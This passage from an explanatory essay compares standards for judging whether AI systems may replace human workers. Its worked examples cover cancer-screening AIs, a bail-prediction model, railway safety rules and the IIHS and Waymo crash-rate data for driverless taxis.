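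Medicine offers mixed evidence on how common drift is. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, found that manufacturers often tested new stents and valves with margins that allowed over 50% more bad outcomes. It warned of drift if each generation is tested only against the one before. Three such steps could more than triple the rate of bad outcomes. But *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) collected the results of 63 registered trials and found that the new treatments were on average slightly better than the old ones. Drift is therefore not inevitable, but it deserves more attention with AI because a company can update software far more often than it can replace a drug.

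The simplest safeguard is to compare each new AI with the original human baseline as well as with earlier AIs. This is harder once the dermatologists have left. The clinic can save a set of photographs with their answers, but after some years its patients and cameras will have changed, and developers may have tuned their systems to those photographs. It could instead keep a few dermatologists to examine a random share of patients, but this would reduce the savings from using AI.

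## Adding the measures into one verdict

If an AI's gains on some measures can offset its losses on others, someone has to weigh them together. Suppose a hospital's radiologists read the scans of 1,000 men whose blood tests suggest prostate cancer, and decide who needs a biopsy. They miss 10 dangerous cancers and send 50 men for unnecessary biopsies. An AI reading the same scans misses 12 dangerous cancers and sends 20 men for unnecessary biopsies. These figures are again invented and represent true long-run rates. The AI fails the every-measure standard because it misses more cancers, but it may still pass the overall standard.

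### Finding the break-even rate

The hospital can make the comparison in five steps.

1. List the harms, each of them once. A hospital that lists both missed cancers and the deaths they cause counts those deaths twice.
2. Count each harm for the radiologists and for the AI, on the same patients or very similar ones.
3. Choose an exchange rate, so that one missed cancer counts for r false alarms.
4. Add up the harms. The radiologists' total is 10r + 50, and the AI's is 12r + 20.
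5. Repeat the sum with other rates to see where the answer changes.

| False alarms per missed cancer (r) | Radiologists' total | AI's total | Better overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 80 | AI |
| 10 | 150 | 140 | AI |
| 15 | 200 | 200 | Equal |
| 20 | 250 | 260 | Radiologists |
| 50 | 550 | 620 | Radiologists |

The AI avoids 30 false alarms but misses two more cancers, so it is better only if one missed cancer counts for fewer than 30 ÷ 2 = 15 false alarms. Doctors who disagree about the exact rate can still agree on the decision, as long as all their rates are on the same side of 15.

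A small change in the number of missed cancers can change the break-even rate a lot, though. The rate rises to 30 if the AI really misses 11 cancers and falls to 10 if it misses 13. The hospital can't tell 11 from 13 with a small study, so it should also repeat the calculation with the best and worst plausible counts.

### Net benefit

Doctors decide how high a patient's risk must be before they act, though they rarely think in terms of exchange rates. In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin used this risk threshold in a method for comparing tests.

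Suppose a man's risk of dangerous cancer is p. The chance of missing a cancer if he skips the biopsy is then p, and the chance that the biopsy is needless if he has it is 1 − p. If a missed cancer is r times as bad as a needless biopsy, the biopsy is worthwhile when p × r exceeds 1 − p. A man who would accept a biopsy at a 10% risk, but not at a lower one, is therefore treating a missed cancer as 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 times as bad as a needless biopsy. That 10% is his *threshold probability*, pₜ.

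The net benefit of a test on n patients is:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × pₜ ÷ (1 − pₜ)

True positives are the cancers found, and false positives are the false alarms. If 100 of the hospital's 1,000 men have dangerous cancer, the radiologists find 90 and the AI finds 88. At a threshold of 10%, the results are:

- radiologists: 0.090 − 0.050 × 1/9 = 0.0844
- AI: 0.088 − 0.020 × 1/9 = 0.0858

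The AI is thus as useful as a test that finds 85.8 cancers per 1,000 men with no false alarms, and the radiologists are as useful as one that finds 84.4. At a threshold of 5%, where a missed cancer counts for 19 false alarms, the radiologists do better, with 87.4 to the AI's 86.9. The two are equal at 6.25%, where a missed cancer counts for 15 false alarms (0.9375 ÷ 0.0625), the same break-even point as before.

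*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical blood marker that would spare 25 of 100 men a needless biopsy but miss three of the group's 25 dangerous cancers. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one cancer should ignore the marker and biopsy everyone, because that gives a net benefit of 16.7 per 100 men, compared with 16.4 using the marker. The doctor could not have decided this from the marker's 88% detection rate alone.

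The method can also include harm from the test itself. Doctors state how many patients they would put through a perfect test to find one case, and the analyst subtracts 1 divided by that number. If the hospital's AI needed an injected dye that the radiologists do not use, and doctors would inject at most 1,000 men to find one cancer, the AI's lead at the 10% threshold would shrink from 0.0013 to 0.0003. If they would inject at most 500, the AI would score below the radiologists.

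Net benefit treats uncertainty very differently from the non-inferiority tests in the previous section. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) argues for generally choosing the option with the best expected result, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. It compares this to choosing between two bus routes home that take 30 and 35 minutes on average. The argument is sound for buses, because a passenger who chooses wrongly loses a few minutes and can switch tomorrow. A hospital that has dismissed its radiologists can't switch back so easily, so it has reason to ask for stronger evidence first. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) acknowledges that clinicians may want more certainty before changing a well-accepted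 practice.

### A scale between the two standards

The AI must win at every possible exchange rate to meet the every-measure standard, but only at the hospital's chosen rate to meet the overall standard. The hospital can also choose a standard between these two, under which the AI must win at every *reasonable* rate. The 2019 guide by Vickers and colleagues recommends a test for clinical use if it meets this intermediate standard.

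Someone has to decide which rates are reasonable. In the 2016 paper, Vickers and colleagues show how a urologist might reason about prostate biopsies. His own threshold is a cancer risk of about 10%, and some colleagues would act at 6% or 7%. He thinks nobody should have a biopsy at a risk below 5%, because that is roughly the risk of an average 70-year-old, and the biopsy causes an infection in about 4% of cases. He expects few patients would refuse one at a risk above 20%. His range of 5–20% means treating one missed cancer as equal to between 19 and 4 false alarms. The hospital's AI wins over most of that range but loses between 15 and 19 false alarms per missed cancer, so it fails this middle standard.

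The 2008 paper by Vickers and colleagues suggests a range of 10–40% for prostate cancer, which treats one missed cancer as equal to between 9 and 1.5 false alarms. The AI would win across that whole range. The difference between the two ranges is partly justified, because the later one concerns only dangerous cancers. But it shows that whoever sets the range may also decide the result, so the hospital should set it before seeing the AI's figures.

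The melanoma clinic's original AI does better on the middle standard. It avoids 900 false alarms for one extra missed melanoma. Vickers and colleagues think a threshold of only 2% or 3% might be plausible for skin biopsies, which are much safer than prostate biopsies. At 2%, a missed melanoma counts as much as 49 false alarms, far fewer than the 900 the AI avoids. Both AIs fail the every-measure standard, but only the hospital's would also fail if the managers considered every reasonable rate.

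With more than two measures, the managers can test only the combination of weights least favourable to the AI, which gives the highest reasonable weight to each measure on which it is worse and the lowest to each on which it is better. If the AI still wins, it wins at every reasonable combination. Suppose the hospital also listed long waits as a measure before the trial, the AI prevents 300 of them, and reasonable people count between 5 and 20 long waits as one false alarm. In the least favourable case, the AI's two extra misses count as 2 × 19 = 38 false alarms. It avoids 30 false alarms, and preventing the long waits is equivalent to avoiding 300 ÷ 20 = 15 more. Since 45 is more than 38, the AI now passes the middle standard.

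### Changing the operating point

The hospital may not have to choose between catching cancers and avoiding unnecessary biopsies. Many diagnostic AIs give each patient a risk score, and the hospital decides how high the score must be to raise an alarm. This threshold is the AI's *operating point*. Lowering it catches more cancers but sends more healthy men for biopsies. The table shows four settings of the same AI, counting nine false alarms as equal to one missed cancer.

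| | Cancers missed | False alarms | Total, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 10 | 50 | 140 |
| AI, fewest alarms | 15 | 8 | 143 |
| AI, original setting | 12 | 20 | 128 |
| AI, more alarms | 9 | 48 | 129 |
| AI, most alarms | 7 | 100 | 163 |

At the original setting, the AI has the lowest total but misses more cancers than the radiologists. If the hospital lowers the alarm level one step, the AI beats them on both kinds of error. The total rises by only one false alarm, which is worth accepting because the result no longer depends on the exchange rate between missed cancers and false alarms. A developer whose AI fails the every-measure standard should therefore try other settings before arguing about weights, and then confirm the chosen setting on new patients.

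Adjusting the AI's setting doesn't always work. If the AI raised 60 false alarms whenever it missed as few cancers as the radiologists, no setting would beat them on both errors, though the original setting might still win overall. The hospital could also ask the radiologists to refer fewer men, and a fair overall comparison would give them the same chance to adjust.

### The bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, applied the same idea to judges' decisions about whether defendants wait for trial in jail or at home. Judges in most American states weigh the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a crime if released, but New York's law told them to consider only missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore trained a machine-learning model on New York City cases to predict who would miss court.

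They simulated what would happen if the model chose whom to jail. A digest of the 2017 working paper by the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance gives the main results:

- with the same number of people in jail, failures to appear in court would fall by 24.7% and other crime by 11.1%;
- with the same rate of failures to appear, the number of people in jail before trial would fall by about 42%.

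The 24.7% is a fall in missed court dates, though summaries often describe it as a fall in crime. A city could also choose a setting between the two and have fewer people in jail and fewer missed court dates, so it would not need to decide how many missed court dates are as bad as a month in jail. Kleinberg and colleagues also found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, and found that a rule could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

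The main difficulty is that nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers could assume he would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. But the judge may have jailed him because of something not in the file, such as threats he made in the courtroom, in which case the assumption makes the model look better than it is.

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by using the differences between judges, who receive cases almost at random. Suppose that lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The researchers take the lenient judges' 90 and let the model pick the ten riskiest to jail. They then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judges released. Everyone in both groups was actually released, so the researchers don't have to guess what a jailed person would have done. If the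 model's 80 miss fewer court dates, the model chose better than the strict judges.

This comparison works only when the model jails more people than the lenient judges do. The headline figures come from a simulation in which the model also releases people whom judges had jailed, so they depend partly on estimates of how those people would have behaved. The study is strong evidence that the model ranks risks better than judges do, but the exact percentages are less certain. The simulation also treats the model's choice as final, but judges who receive such risk scores often override them.

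### When the AI gets the easier cases

An AI can also average better than the workers because it gets easier cases. Suppose the hospital first tries its AI in routine use and gives it mostly clear scans, while the radiologists keep most of the difficult ones.

| Errors | Radiologists | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult scans | 80 of 800 (10%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Easy scans | 2 of 200 (1%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
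| All scans | 82 of 1,000 (8.2%) | 46 of 1,000 (4.6%) |

The AI is worse than the radiologists on both difficult and easy scans, yet its overall error rate is little more than half theirs. Statisticians call this *Simpson's paradox*. If the hospital relied on the overall rates and gave the AI all 2,000 scans, errors would rise from 128 to 170, whereas they would fall to 110 if the radiologists read them all.

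An AI that passes difficult cases to a person improves its own record and worsens the person's, even if no one intends to mislead. The best remedy is to give the AI and the person the same cases. Where that is impossible, an analyst can calculate their error rates at each level of difficulty and apply those rates to the mix of cases the AI would receive. McGeechan (2014) recommends a similar correction for net benefit when the patients in a study have a different spread of risks from those who will get the test.

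A manager who applies the overall standard still has to separate the cases in this way to predict the total correctly. They can accept an AI that does worse on difficult scans if the corrected total is better.

### Two rules that use totals

The French rule for automated road transport, described at the start, grew out of a railway principle called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good"). GAMAB compares a new system's total risk with that of a similar existing one. According to STRMTG, a 2003 decree made the principle, under the name GAME, compulsory for urban guided transport such as metros and trams.

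Suppose an existing metro line has six serious injuries a year, four from falls onto the track and two from collisions. A driverless line with platform doors would have one from falls and three from collisions. It passes because four injuries are fewer than six, even though injuries from collisions increase. Since all the harms are serious injuries, they can be added without deciding how much one type counts against another. The rule also doesn't allow a replacement to be even slightly less safe overall, so a series of replacements cannot get gradually worse as the melanoma AIs did.

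GAMAB requires a suitable system to compare with, and new technology may not have one. When engineers have neither established rules nor a reference system, they fall back on an explicit estimate of risk, according to the trade magazine Global Railway Review. STRMTG's *Technical Guide for “GAME” demonstration for ARTS* sets out such an analysis for automated road transport systems with innovative functions.

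Employers may prefer to add up costs. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, the organisational model mentioned earlier, gives a task to the AI if:

AI's cost + λ × AI's risk < worker's cost + λ × worker's risk

Here λ is how strongly the organisation cares about risk. The AI's risk is a weighted sum of three parts: unreliable work, legal trouble and damage to reputation. Suppose an insurer pays €30 per claim for human work and expects errors to cost another €4. The AI costs €5 per claim, plus €10 for unreliability, €12 for legal risk and €6 for reputation. With λ set at 1, the AI's total is €33 and the human total is €34, so the AI handles all the claims. If legal risk rises by €2, the AI's total becomes €35 and people handle all the claims.

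The rule helps predict what a cost-conscious company will do, but it is a poor test of whether customers will be better off. A wrongly refused claim carries only the weight the company chooses to give it, and a customer who never complains may cost the company nothing. Under the model, replacing the most skilled workers first can also look best, because the model assumes that pay rises with skill. If skilled workers make fewer errors, their lower risk should count against replacing them, but the paper's threshold for replacement holds that risk fixed.

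### Combining totals with limits

Many people want an overall improvement but would refuse to pay for it with certain losses. They can combine an overall target with floors. In general form, the AI may replace the people if it meets both conditions:

w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ ≤ (1 − g) × (w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ)

aᵢ ≤ fᵢ for every protected measure i

The weights w, the AI's harms a and the human workers' harms h are as before. The required overall improvement is g, and fᵢ is the most harm allowed on a protected measure. Without any protected measures, this rule is an overall standard. If every measure is protected and each limit is set at the human level, the AI must do no worse than the human workers on any of them, as under the every-measure standard.

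Suppose the hospital requires a 5% overall improvement and no more than 10 missed cancers. If one missed cancer counts as much as nine false alarms, the radiologists' total is 140, so the AI's may be at most 133. The AI's original setting meets the overall target with a total of 128, but it misses 12 cancers, which is over the limit. The setting with more alarms meets both requirements, with a total of 129 and nine missed cancers.

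Railway engineers also use such limits. Global Railway Review describes maximum rates for technical failures that could have critical or catastrophic consequences, and aircraft rules limit catastrophic failures too. A system that exceeds one of these limits is unacceptable even if its total is low.

Floors create two problems. First, the people who do the work now may not meet them. If the hospital allowed only eight missed cancers, it would reject the AI that misses nine and keep radiologists who miss ten. Second, companies may do no more than a floor requires. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, a firm that must leave a minimum share of the work to people leaves them exactly that share if every worker costs more than the AI. A regulator should therefore set a floor at the level it wants.

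Managers who cannot agree on weights can rank the measures instead. In the strictest version, they compare missed cancers first and look at false alarms only if the AI and the radiologists miss exactly the same number. An AI that missed 9.9 cancers and raised 900 false alarms would then beat radiologists who missed 10 and raised 50, a result few hospitals would want.

A more sensible method is to set a target for the most important measure, then compare the options that meet it on the next measure. The hospital could require at most 10 missed cancers and then choose the option with the fewest false alarms. The radiologists and two of the AI's settings meet the target, so the hospital would choose the setting with 48 false alarms. This method needs no exchange rate, but it gives no credit for going beyond the target, so the setting that misses only seven cancers gains nothing from finding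 two more.

Replacing the fixed target with a margin can make the ranking circular. If the hospital treats a difference of one missed cancer as a tie and then compares false alarms, it could rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

| System | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50 |
| B | 11 | 40 |
| C | 12 | 30 |

B beats A because they tie on missed cancers and B raises fewer false alarms. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because C misses two more cancers than A. A hospital that compared each new system only with its current one could replace A with B, B with C and C with A, then repeat the cycle. Applying a single limit on missed cancers to all three systems prevents this.

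## Driverless cars under both standards

Driverless taxis are one of the few cases in which an AI has already replaced people in several cities and there is a large public record of how it performed. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, compared that record with human driving. Overall, Waymo's cars crashed far less often than human drivers, but they crashed slightly more often in one city, Austin, and slightly more often with cyclists.

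### How IIHS counted the crashes

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo's cars with about 222 billion miles by human drivers in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, all driven between 2021 and 2024. The human miles exclude freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time.

Counting the crashes was harder. Figures for human drivers come from police reports, and drivers leave more than half of their crashes unreported, including about a third of those that injure someone. Companies with automated cars must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Until June 2025 they had to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park.

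Teoh and his two colleagues therefore read the companies' reports one by one and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each incident if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. The 1,692 records described 977 separate incidents. They removed those that were not real crashes, did not happen on public roads or happened under manual control, and two with no usable description, which left 736. They judged that a person would certainly or possibly have reported 159 of these. Waymo's cars were in 89 of the 159, and 64 of those 89 happened with no driver.

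The result depends heavily on that judgement. Waymo's driverless cars were in 372 of the 736 crashes. If all 372 counted, Waymo's crash rate would be 83% above the human rate. If only the 25 clear cases counted, it would be 88% below. The researchers also counted 39 doubtful cases, which works against Waymo. They set aside the other 308, and Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if a person would have reported about 139 of those. That is unlikely, because the police were involved in some way in only 16% of the crashes set aside across all companies.

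### Better in total, worse in Austin

| | Driverless Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo, crashes per million miles | People, crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

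Waymo's overall crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.40. If all crashes count equally, the cars easily pass the overall standard, since even the top of the interval means 60% fewer crashes. Waymo and human drivers divided their miles differently among the four cities, which could distort the total as the easy scans did in the hospital example. But weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's miles there only changes the reduction from 68% to 67%.

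If each city counts as a separate measure, the cars fail the every-measure standard because of Austin. Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there and had two crashes, compared with the 1.93 expected at the human rate. With one crash fewer, its rate would have been 1.80 per million miles, 48% below the human rate. With so few crashes, a standard confidence interval for Waymo's rate runs from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Even if the cars were as safe in Austin as they were overall, they would have had about a one-in-eight chance of two or more crashes there.

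The paper reports that Waymo's rate in Austin is 3% above the human rate, while IIHS's press release, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reports 4%. The difference is probably only due to rounding, since the rounded rates in the table differ by 3.4% and the unrounded rates by 3.6%.

Dividing the crashes by type instead of city gives a similar picture.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate ÷ human rate | 95% interval |
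|---|---|---|---|
| Side impact or angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Front-to-rear | 19 | 0.30 | 0.19 to 0.47 |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.23 | 0.12 to 0.45 |
| Head-on | 3 | 0.45 | 0.14 to 1.38 |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| With a motorcyclist | 1 | 0.40 | 0.06 to 2.81 |
| Reversing | 1 | 0.38 | 0.05 to 2.69 |
| Into a fixed object | 1 | 0.15 | 0.02 to 1.09 |
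| Single-vehicle rollover | 0 | 0 | Not given |

On the observed figures alone, the cars do worse than people on one of ten crash types, crashes with cyclists. Waymo had three of these crashes, compared with 2.5 expected at the human rate. With two, its rate would have been 0.79 times the human rate. Teoh and colleagues found only one cyclist crash at any company that a person would clearly have reported, so a person might not have reported at least two of Waymo's three.

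A regulator who demanded statistical proof would reach a different verdict, because the whole interval lies below the human rate for only three types. Fifty million miles are enough to show that the cars are no worse than people on those three, but too few to settle the other seven. The unsettled types include pedestrians, even though the observed rate there is only a quarter of the human one. The data do not show that the cars are worse than people on any type.

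Across all companies, the researchers thought the automated car was or may have been the main contributor in three of five cyclist crashes, compared with 23 of all 159 crashes. Five crashes are too few to prove much, but the cyclist figures are still worth watching because a fault in how the cars respond to cyclists would first appear as a pattern like this one.

Deaths are even harder to compare. None of the companies reported a fatal crash during the study. But at the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in only about one fatal crash, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

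### Slow streets and empty cars

Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. A fifth of the human crashes happened on roads with limits above 45, where Waymo had none. Nobody has published how many miles Waymo or human drivers covered on each kind of road, so Teoh and colleagues could not correct for the difference.

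Waymo's choice of streets could bias the comparison in either direction. Crashes on slow streets tend to be milder, which makes Waymo's injury figures look better. But dense city streets also have more crashes per mile than suburban roads, which raises Waymo's crash rate. In the San Francisco area, for instance, Waymo drove mainly in the city, while the human figures also cover Oakland and other surrounding places. So the results are good evidence about the streets Waymo has chosen, but they show little about how its cars would do on fast rural roads.

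Of the 64 crashes, 31 involved a Waymo car with nobody in it, and 25 of those damaged only property, compared with 18 of the 33 in which someone was in the car. An empty car has no passenger to hurt, which explains part of the 81% reduction in injury crashes but does not affect the 68% reduction in all crashes. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which an airbag inflated have fallen about as much as crashes with an injury. This suggests that empty seats account for only a small part of the benefit.

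Empty cars also add traffic. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from state data that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. A car that drives two miles to carry somebody one mile has two miles' worth of crashes. At the IIHS rates, Waymo's cars could drive up to 3.2 miles for each human mile they replace before total crashes rose, but only 1.5 in San Francisco. Crashes there would therefore increase if two Waymo miles replaced each mile people used to drive in their own cars, but would probably fall if they replaced each mile people used to ride in ordinary taxis, which also drive around empty.

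The study's human baseline is the average driver. The careful and competent driver of British law would need 68% fewer crashes than the average driver to match Waymo's record, and nobody has the mileage figures to check whether such a driver achieves this.

Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo reports that its cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall. Compared only with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, they had 86% and 90% fewer, so modern safety equipment in ordinary cars closes very little of the gap.

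### Waymo's figures since then

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, more than five times as many as IIHS studied. Waymo published the new results in late September, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These results again exclude freeways, where the cars have driven only a limited distance.

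| Crashes in which someone was hurt | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| With a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| In Austin | 68 | 11 | 84% |

Neither apparent failure shows up in the newer data. Waymo's cars have now driven 21 million miles in Austin, 38 times as many as in the IIHS study, and they injure people far less often there than human drivers do. The new figures do not strictly overturn the old ones, because they count injury crashes, while IIHS counted every crash that a person might report. Even in the IIHS data, Waymo had no injury crashes in Austin. Still, the new figures make it likely that both earlier results came from chance.

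The improvement looks larger under Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate, which is much higher than IIHS's. Waymo puts the rate at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS put it at 1.49. In San Francisco the figures are 6.71 and 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of the injury crashes people do not report and gives more weight to the busy areas where its cars do most of their driving. Both adjustments are reasonable, but together they more than double the number of crashes the cars appear to prevent.

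A crude check is to compare Waymo's newer record with the human rates from IIHS. This comparison is biased against Waymo because companies report nearly every injury and people do not. It also mixes different years and cities. Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would be 55% below the human rate instead of 82%. The number of cyclist crashes expected at the human rate would fall from 65 to about 14. Waymo's nine would still be fewer, but the interval would run from 0.30 to 1.25 times the human rate. The cars pass the overall standard with either baseline, but whether they have been shown to be no worse for cyclists depends on which baseline the regulator accepts.

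Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo pools the results of all its software versions, so the good record of older versions could obscure, for a while, a new version that drove worse. A single city can also have very little data on the worst crashes. In a mid-2026 update, Waymo reported no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where it would have expected about 1.2 with human drivers. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a 30% chance of the same result.

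Raw counts can mislead in the opposite direction. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while its crashes per mile fell.

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for one. By the calculation described earlier, even a fleet with no deaths would need to drive about 275 million miles to show that it kills no more people than human drivers do. Waymo was just short of that total in June.

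### Companies that do not publish their mileage

No comparable figures exist for other robotaxi companies. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, Waymo is the only major operator that voluntarily reports its driverless mileage.

Cruise's crash count is hard to interpret without its mileage. Its driverless cars had 41 crashes that a human driver might have reported, compared with Waymo's 64. If Cruise had driven 32 million miles, it would have been as safe as Waymo, and if it had driven 10 million, it would have been about as safe as the average person. Teoh and colleagues judged that Cruise's cars were or may have been the main contributor in 22% of these crashes and Waymo's in 16%, but that is a difference of a few crashes, so it is weak evidence of which company was safer. For Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi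 company, they found ten reportable crashes, including those with a driver on board, but no mileage from which to calculate a crash rate.

A regulator therefore needs these companies' mileage before applying either standard to them. Teoh and colleagues recommend that every operator report it by month and place, and separately for cars with and without a human driver. They also warn that researchers cannot keep reading crash reports by hand as fleets grow. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, thinks the current system is inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars. Meanwhile, Waymo's good record should not count as evidence for its competitors.

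### Harm without a crash

Crash rates leave out dangerous driving that happens not to hit anyone. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. The car hit nobody, and Waymo recalled its software that December to correct the problem. The National Transportation Safety Board, another federal agency, is examining a different case, in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

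Blocking emergency vehicles is similar. A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine, as in the incidents San Francisco's fire department complained about, can delay help for someone a mile away. Waymo counts crashes in which another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its car, even if the car may have contributed, because police records leave out human-driven vehicles in the same position. This makes the comparison with human drivers fair, but it also means that neither set of figures includes harm a vehicle causes without contact, such as delaying a fire engine.

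Adding these incidents as further measures would be difficult, because a regulator would need to know how often per mile human drivers pass stopped school buses or block fire engines, and the police learn of such offences only when somebody sees and reports them. A legal limit is more practical because it needs no human baseline. Families for Safe Streets, an American organisation of people who have lost relatives in crashes or been hurt themselves, proposes one called "Lawful AV". A company whose cars keep breaking traffic law would face a review, then suspension, then the loss of its permit, even if nobody was hurt. Marco Conner, the group's policy counsel, gives passing stopped school buses and blocking crosswalks as examples in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*.

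### Ten times safer on average, never worse anywhere

The same group published a safety standard in June 2026 that combines an overall target with an every-measure rule. Families for Safe Streets' *Safety First, Always* calls it the Gain and Guard Rule. Before a company can deploy its cars at full commercial scale, it must meet two conditions:

- *Gain*: the cars' rates of deaths, injuries and crashes are at least ten times lower than those of human drivers, on average across all the conditions in which they may drive;
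- *Guard*: none of these rates is higher than the human rate in any single operational design domain.

An *operational design domain* is the set of places, roads, hours and weather in which an automated car is built and allowed to drive. Each domain counts toward the average in proportion to how much the cars drive in it. In an invented example, a company's cars drive 98 million miles by day and 2 million on rainy nights.

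| Crashes | Human drivers, same miles | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 392 | 20 |
| Rainy nights | 16 | 18 |
| Total | 408 | 38 |

The cars are nearly eleven times as safe as human drivers overall, so they meet the Gain condition. They fail the Guard condition because they do worse than humans on rainy nights. The company could pass both by not driving on rainy nights. This option is an advantage of using domains as the measures. If the measure were safety around cyclists, the company could not withdraw in the same way, because it cannot keep its cars away from cyclists in an ordinary city.

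But the Guard condition does not protect cyclists directly, because cars that hit more cyclists but fewer people in total could satisfy it in every domain. The framework partly covers this gap by separately requiring the cars to detect people equally well whatever their skin tone, age, body type or mobility device.

Andrew Miller, who writes about automated driving, contributed to the framework and endorses it. In his review of it, *Ten Times Safer* (Changing Lanes, 2026), he argues that the tenfold target is realistic because Waymo already meets it. He is right about serious injuries, where Waymo's cars are about 19 times as safe as human drivers by the company's latest figures. But the 82% reduction in injury crashes is only 5.6-fold, and the IIHS figure for all crashes is 3.2-fold. The rule requires a tenfold reduction in deaths, injuries and crashes, so Waymo would not yet pass on its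 published record.

This makes the harm from waiting more important than Miller suggests. The framework addresses RAND's argument for early release by letting less safe cars drive in limited numbers. It has five stages, from simulation to full deployment, and regulators decide when a company may move to the next one. Cars that are two or four times as safe as people could, for example, run in supervised pilot projects. Waymo would probably qualify for these. It estimates that its cars, which drive more than 4 million miles a week, prevent about 13 injury crashes in that time. That estimate uses Waymo's own human baseline, but even if the true number is half that, a pilot project that kept most of its cars off the road would lead to several more injury crashes a week.

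Miller's main objection is that nobody can check the Guard condition for deaths. Deaths are rare, and the rule divides them among ever smaller domains. A regulator might then ban a whole fleet because of one unlucky death in a small domain, or dismiss a real danger as chance. The problem gets worse as cars get safer, because there are fewer deaths to count.

He proposes to judge each domain by events that happen more often, namely injuries, crashes, insurance claims and illegal driving that hurts nobody. He also wants the states to agree in advance on a shared list of domains, and on how much data a domain needs before its results count. A calculation shows how much this would help. Suppose that a fleet truly has a third of the human rate, as Waymo's did in the IIHS study, and must show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than people in one domain. To have about an 80% chance of succeeding,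 it would have to drive roughly this far:

| Event | Miles needed in each domain |
|---|---|
| Crashes that people report | 3 million |
| Injury crashes | 8 million |
| Crashes with cyclists | 230 million |
| Deaths | 1.1 billion |

Miller's repair therefore works for crashes and injuries in a domain the size of a city. Waymo had driven less than a fifth of the necessary distance in Austin when IIHS examined it, so a minimum-data rule would have prevented anyone from drawing conclusions from two crashes. The repair does not work for cyclists within a single domain, so a regulator would have to combine cyclist data from many cities. It also has the weakness, described earlier, of any test that uses minor crashes as a proxy for deaths.

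### Cars without steering wheels

American law has its own versions of the two standards. Federal rules describe many parts that a car must have, such as mirrors and windscreen wipers, and a robotaxi designed without a driver's seat may have no use for them. Under the U.S. Code's *49 USC 30113*, the government can exempt a vehicle from these rules if the exemption is in the public interest and meets one of four conditions. Two of the four concern financial hardship and low-emission vehicles. The other two are tests of safety:

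- the exemption helps to develop or test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the rule it replaces;
- the rule would keep the company from selling a vehicle whose *overall* safety is at least equal to that of vehicles without an exemption.

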